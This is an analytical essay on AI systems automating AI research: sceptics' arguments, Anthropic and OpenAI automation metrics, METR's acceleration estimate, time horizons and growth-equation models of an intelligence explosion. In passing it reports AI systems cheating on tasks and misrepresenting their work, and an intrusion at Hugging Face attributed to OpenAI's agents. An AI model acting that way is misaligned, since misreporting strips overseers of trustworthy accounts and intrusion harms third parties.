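Newman's threshold may be too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that teams of agents might work surprisingly well on many large software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could document their work and track tasks far more thoroughly than a human team would. The essay also reports a suggestion to measure a project's difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs, rather than the time one person would need alone. Scalyr would then count as ten years instead of 100, which removes about three doublings,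 or roughly a year.

In a comment on Newman's essay, a reader who works on language models raised another objection. In his experience, the average research project takes three to four months and even a major one rarely takes more than nine, so AI research may be easier to automate than large-scale software engineering. This is a serious problem for Newman's dates, because the loop needs AI systems that can do AI research, not ones that can build Scalyr. But a company's whole training process is much larger than any single experiment, and someone has to make the parts fit together.

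The expanding-pie argument rules out the stage in the AI Futures Project's model at which human researchers become obsolete, but it still allows for very rapid progress. If the argument is right, a company that dismissed its researchers would slow down, however good its AI systems were. Narayanan points out that successive generations of programming tools each made software engineers nearly ten times as productive, while the number of engineers grew by a factor of about 10,000. That history shows how demand can grow when work gets cheaper, but it is a less certain guide to AI because none of the earlier tools could decide what to build.

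### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is mainly about what happens after a company has built a powerful system. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

They describe four stages. Researchers improve a technology's basic methods, companies turn these into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Narayanan's keynote illustrates the last stage with electric factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the factory around the assembly line, and also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects a similar process to take decades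 with AI and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering.

Narayanan also expects people to stay in control of AI, as a crane operator controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. One reason is that AI agents are still unreliable. An agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and then a company could safely leave those tasks to it. But if it fails unpredictably at any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. They say such control does not seem particularly hard.

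This is why they do not think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. In their view, better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan adds that a company could claim recursive self-improvement after an AI system had merely tested many small changes to its own design and kept those that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other extreme, the term would require an AI system to replace the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Clark, by contrast, thinks full automation would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

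Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions that must change how they work before they benefit from AI. It is weaker for an AI company that uses its own model, because the company does not need approval from customers or regulators and its staff already know the technology. The rapid rise in AI-led research that Anthropic reported does not look like the slow adoption of electric motors. Some harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also do not depend on customers adopting a product.

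One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows that a product change can quickly remove a barrier that looked like a slow-changing human habit. OpenAI's "thinking" models spend longer reasoning before they answer, and almost a year after their release fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. O'Reilly gives the figures as less than 1% of free users and less than 7% of paying users. As the guide acknowledges, use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically.

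Slow adoption could still hold back research by limiting the money available for it. Technologik argues that companies must eventually justify the cost of training with income from customers, whose use of the models also produces valuable data. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold. But investors have been willing to fund losses in the hope of future gains, so this constraint might take years to have an effect, whereas an intelligence explosion could happen in months.

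If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments would have years to respond after a company automated its research. People who expect a fast transition think the automation itself could leave too little time. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If both predictions clearly failed, that would undermine their view that few real-world tasks leave much room for superhuman performance.

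### How the sceptics' claims have changed

The claim that self-improvement is far away has weakened. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. By July 2026, Narayanan described it as achievable in the laboratory and asked what would follow if a company succeeded within a year. He probably meant the narrower kind of self-improvement, since he still thought humanlike AI was a very long way off. His case now depends more on the argument that self-improvement would change little immediately than on the limits of what AI systems can do.

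Newman's dates also look less plausible now. He wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028 seemed "unambiguously inconsistent" with the trend. At the three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, his 16 doublings would end in late 2029, and AI systems would be completing projects of several months by around March 2028. His claim about large projects has not been refuted, mainly because no one has tested it. The trend is based on self-contained tasks, all far smaller than Scalyr.

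Lambert predicted in March 2026 that the year would "feel like a huge step", but that in retrospect progress would look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He expects this era of steady, imperfect self-improvement to last a few years. A year of rapid progress cannot show whether progress is exponential, because growth that later levels off also looks exponential at first.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, makes the stricter claim that AI cannot yet fully automate any job that existed in 2022. Even if this remains true, it is a poor test of whether research is accelerating, because by Amdahl's law AI could make a research team ten times faster while people still did a tenth of every job.

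## How much AI research AI systems do now

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and lead about a quarter of its research and development. But after an 11-week examination of the company's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as they used to.

Public debate often confuses four quantities:

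| Quantity | What it measures | Latest figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the code a company adopts comes from AI systems | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Delegation | How much of the research work AI systems lead while people supervise | 26% (August 2026) |
| Uplift | How many times more productive staff are with AI than without it | About 12, by the staff's own estimates (October 2026) |
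| Acceleration | How many times faster AI systems improve than they used to | About 2 (October 2026) |

A high value on one of these measures does not guarantee a high value on the next. An engineer who tells an AI system exactly what to write may type no code but still lead every task. A company can also delegate a lot of work to AI and gain little, because people have to check the results or because AI does jobs that no one would have bothered with. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the project among work that would not otherwise have happened. Even if staff become far more productive, progress may still be limited by experimental compute or by tasks that AI cannot speed up, as Amdahl's law implies.

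### Code

Anthropic reports that it can attribute to Claude over 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that presented the figure as a share of engineers rather than of code.

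The true share may be higher. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they count scripts and experimental code. The eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 supports their estimate. If people had still written 20% of the code, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which seems unlikely given that one employee had written no code for about five months.

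More code does not always mean more progress. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agreed. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

AI systems have improved fastest on programming tasks with a clear score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster.

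The test is evidence that Claude improved greatly in a year and now far outperforms people at this kind of work, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The result depends on how inefficient the original code was, and experts have already spent years working on the company's real training code.

### Delegated work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index puts 26% of the work of making its models at AL4, the second-highest of six levels of automation, where Claude leads and a person supervises. According to Globaia, a website that charts global trends, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and estimated each month how much of each one Claude did.

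The share of work at AL4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. Some accounts start in February, for which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives a figure of less than 1%. By August, AI was leading or closely collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that none of it was fully autonomous.

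Claude itself rates the work, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic checked these ratings against those of its staff, and they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the levels are hard to tell apart even for people who know the work. A monthly change of a few points may therefore be noise, but a rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss that way. The bigger uncertainty is how much the AI-led work matters, because the index measures who does a task, not how much the task adds to the next model.

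In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). About two months earlier, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told a reporter for The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*).

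By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the staff worked. The median member of the research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These numbers show how much researchers rely on agents, but they don't measure how much research the agents get done. An agent may work for eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on an idea that leads nowhere.

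OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could bias the success rate upwards, because it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a bug than whether it interpreted an experiment correctly.

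Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the rise. It also found that researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help. Attendance at several teams' advice sessions fell, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is modest, but hard to explain unless agents were solving real problems.

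Less is known about other companies. Chan and colleagues quote a statement in which Google told METR that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That could be true whether AI was doing 5% or 95% of the work.

### Research taste and loosely specified tasks

People still make most of the important decisions. Epoch AI divided the work of leading AI companies into 62 tasks and gave its best guess of how much of each task AI usually does. Globaia reports that AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but only assists people in choosing what to work on, allocating compute and deciding what to release.

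OpenAI similarly found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent could choose the direction of a month-long project in one paragraph.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It searched research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

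The researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments, so their choices were easy to improve on. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both results hold generally, more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be weak for Mythos Preview to choose better than them overall. The judge was also a Claude model and might have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, since every model was tested on the same moments.

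Other tests of research taste have had similar results. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work, and P-Zero Research's results with Opus 5 support this. None of these tests required a model to find an important question by itself and work on it for months.

AI systems are getting much better at tasks with loose instructions. On the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, and finished two or three days' work in about two hours.

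The instructions were vague, but the goal was clear, because everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Claude also judged its own company's success rate, and staff may have learned which tasks to give it. The 76% therefore doesn't measure Claude's chance of succeeding at an open-ended research question.

Two experiments show how much a clear goal matters. In one, Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using $18,000 of computing and a total of 800 working hours, about ten times what two people work in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but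 people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In the experiment that AI as Normal Technology described, agents received research questions with no score to improve, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The difference suggests that agents can now search effectively for a better result when they get feedback on how well they are doing, but are much worse at judging their own progress. The comparison is rough, because the questions, models and standards also differed.

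AI systems still fail even some tasks with clear answers. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of debugging research code that experienced researchers can pass in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to check work that appears to be finished. But they also report that an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can produce acceptable research, but not that it can do so reliably or at the highest level, since workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference.

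### Estimates of uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded extra jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

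METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. It pointed out that staff had put little effort into answering them, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

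People's estimates of their own speed are hard to trust, because people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI systems are far better now, so the trial is weak evidence of how they affect programmers' speed today.

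The trial is now hard to repeat because many programmers do not want to do tasks without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced newer data, but programmers who expected AI to help most were more likely to decline to take part or withhold tasks, so the data probably understate AI's benefit.

A twelvefold uplift could be consistent with a company progressing only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if AI sped up about 55% of the process twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. An explanation at least as likely is that the staff overestimate their gains. If the bottleneck is real, the company would gain little from even better AI assistants until it removed the bottleneck.

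### What time horizons show

Time horizons avoid the problem of self-assessment by measuring the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Anthropic cites horizons, at a 50% success rate, of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing depend on which models they include. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR also raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this faster rate. In early 2026, METR removed some flawed tasks, added longer ones and found faster growth. Among current estimates, Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023,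 and Chan and colleagues use roughly three months since 2024.

The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, about sevenfold if it doubles every 129 days, and 16-fold if it doubles every three months. Growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than the old trend, but it has not necessarily kept accelerating. In Anthropic's examples, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' spending on compute.

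The measure is also near its limit. METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and said that it could not measure much beyond this without new tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the longest task lasts 30 hours. He used Mythos Preview's results on other benchmarks to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than any of METR's tasks.

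Time horizons at 80% success are shorter, so METR can still measure them. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but a little over an hour at 80%, which helps to explain why people still have to step in so often. Todd estimated that Mythos would reach six hours at 80% success, which would be six months of progress in two months. METR later measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half his estimate, which puts Mythos roughly on the existing trend.

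### Whether progress itself has sped up

METR's investigation of Anthropic used a different measure, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between August 12th and October 29th, METR's researchers examined scores for released and unreleased models, examined data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. That makes progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

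The acceleration was hard to see from outside. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included the newest models.

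The result depends on several choices. In spring 2026, Anthropic calculated that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR added models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

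METR sees two possible reasons for that last result. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its apparent acceleration was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

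Even an exact ratio would need careful interpretation. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The index's scale is arbitrary, so a gain from 160 to 170 may not be as large in practice as a gain from 130 to 140.

METR attributes the acceleration to AI mainly because it is confident that the usual alternative, faster growth in training compute, did not occur. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure suggests. For example, if compute growth had supplied half of the original 15 points a year and kept adding the same number of points, software's contribution would have risen from 7.5 points to 21.5, almost three times as much.

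METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but calls this a tentative estimate and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

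Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

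The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had given this pace less than a 4% chance, even with its most bullish forecaster's settings. On November 10th, all six people who wrote its new forecast said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

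The finding may also affect how Anthropic has to treat its models. The company's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading of the policy and the November assessment, Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

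A twofold acceleration does not show whether progress will keep speeding up. Globaia cites an analysis by three writers at Scheme, who argue that a single jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop. If one unusually large training run produced the jump, they think the real speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation, but a year of data from one company is too little to rule it out.

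Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports implied a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. If the index rises 15 points in a year, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive by the end of that year, while a 15% gain makes it about eight times as productive.

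By those numbers, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The 9% could be too high, since it relies on the kind of self-reported uplift that METR distrusts. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain per point had been increasing, so an average since coding agents launched may understate the effect of the newest models.

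## Whether AI labour can outrun diminishing returns

Under full automation, better AI systems would supply more research labour. But good ideas get harder to find as research advances, so each further gain needs more labour than the last. Progress accelerates only if the supply of labour grows faster than the need for it. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two, but it depends on numbers that are hard to measure.

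### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues adapt an equation from the study of economic growth, which Ord traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency.
- *dA/dt* is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- *E* is the effective amount of research labour. A researcher who works twice as fast counts double.
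- *λ* (lambda) is the return to adding labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
- *β* (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

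If β is 1, the percentage growth achieved by the same staff halves each time A doubles, so a company can keep growth steady only by hiring. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers to maintain a constant rate of progress.

### What full automation changes

In those fields, better technology does not automatically produce more researchers. In a fully automated AI company, it would. If the company halved the computing that each automated researcher needs, it could run twice as many on the same chips, so E would rise in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the equation, and leaving out a constant, gives:

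growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If λ is smaller, each improvement still helps to produce the next, but the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. Chan and colleagues express the condition as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

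Here, r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

The step from A to E works for inference efficiency, because copies that need less compute can be run in greater numbers, but it is less secure for training efficiency. More efficient training produces a more capable system rather than more copies, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord objects that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers soars but their intelligence does not. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

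### An acceleration and a fizzle

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency.

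The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which together take about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace would take about five weeks.

With λ at 0.7 and β at 1.0, the same calculation shows growth slowing. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, so the next doubling takes about 23% longer.

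| | Acceleration | Fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.40 | 0.7 |
| β | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| r | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 123% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | About two weeks | About two years |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | Almost nine years |
| Gain in A after 17 months | About 500-fold | About eightfold |

Neither calculation should be extended indefinitely. If the doublings in the first case kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits, but no one knows how far away those limits are. A tenfold acceleration requires r to stay high while efficiency rises about 360-fold.

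Both calculations also start from today's pace, although a company that suddenly gained millions of automated researchers would probably speed up immediately. This initial jump matters most in the fizzle. Suppose that full automation at first made progress ten times faster, and that each doubling then took 23% longer than the last. The first five doublings would take less than four months, compared with almost two years at today's pace. Progress would slow to today's pace after about 17 months.

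An intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress compressed into months, is therefore still possible if r is below 1. It would come from the initial jump in labour and would fade unless something else sustained it.

### How researchers estimate r

If progress has been steady, r is simple to calculate in principle. It is the number of times A doubled over some period divided by the number of times research labour doubled. If A doubled three times while labour doubled twice, r is 1.5.

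In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this reasoning to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They took the growth of A from earlier studies of software progress in each field. As a stand-in for research labour, they counted the papers published each year in a large database, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. They then estimated r with a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values as well as a central one.

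Chan and colleagues' central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. However, the 90% intervals are very wide, and only the one for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. If β is 1, an r of 0.38 makes each doubling take about 50% longer than the last, whereas an r of 3.21 makes each take almost 80% less time.

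These intervals cover only the uncertainty within the method. A bigger worry is that computing power grew quickly over the same period, and some algorithms work well only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Crediting researchers with the whole gain overestimates what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, and so overestimates r.

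This problem may explain the average λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's account of the equation, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The forecast speed depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio, r. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

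Other errors have the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill's count of language-model papers misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. They suspect that including more academic research would raise r, because academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than AI companies' have. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the software tools around a model. Gains in capability may also add more to research than the equation allows for.

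Ho and Whitfill tried to avoid counting papers by using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year, so the estimate of r is just below 1.

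This figure assumes that labour and computing both grow. If only labour grows, and computing keeps its two-thirds weight, automation can increase only the remaining third of the input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of r would then need to be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. Whether that adjustment is right depends on how heavily research relies on experimental compute, which is still unsettled.

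The historical data therefore make acceleration plausible but do not show that it is likely. Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion and think experiments would provide better evidence, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much they discover.

### Whether huge numbers of researchers can work at once

Even accurate historical estimates might not apply to an automated workforce. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked this kind of equation against growth of a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold or more. Taken literally, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase with λ at 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times faster, so algorithmic efficiency would double in about 12 minutes. With λ at 0.7, it would still double in about a day.

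These results are absurd. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, explains what the equation leaves out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles all its factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one idea. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that hires more engineers to raise its productivity. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

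He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology limits how much labour a project can absorb. Better technology raises the limit, and the outcome depends on how quickly it does so:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual condition on r still decides the outcome.
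- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may bring faster progress that does not keep accelerating.

On this account, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. Automating research on a fixed stock of chips will not produce one if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, an explosion still depends on parallelization, which has hardly been studied. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for it, and especially to forecasts of its timing.

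Automated researchers could raise the limit sharply because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make their AI systems more varied, though today's copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

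A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues offers some early evidence. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors had already worked on extensively. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

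This suggests that agents use up easy ideas quickly, so spending more on agents soon brings little. But the agents' curve came from a single run on one narrow problem, and running agents for longer is different from running more of them. Trammell proposes a better test, in which larger and larger groups of agents would work on the same problem for a fixed period, to find the size at which they mostly repeat each other's work.

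### The feedback loop before full automation

AI companies have not reached full automation, so their research effort does not yet rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition that also covers partial automation. They describe the feedback as a chain of three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable.
2. More capable systems increase the company's effective research effort.
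3. Greater research effort improves algorithms faster, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself only when that product exceeds 1. If 1% better algorithms led to 0.8% more research effort, and 1% more effort could sustain 1.1% better algorithms, the loop's strength would be 0.88, too low for progress to accelerate by itself.

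The third link is r, with research effort now including experimental and inference compute as well as people. Under the simple version of full automation, 1% better algorithms produce 1% more labour. If only labour matters, the first two links then multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r must be above 1. Before full automation, r must be higher because research effort responds less to better algorithms.

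Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on the links. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been growing about threefold a year. To measure the first link, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that doubling efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling compute does. On that assumption, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

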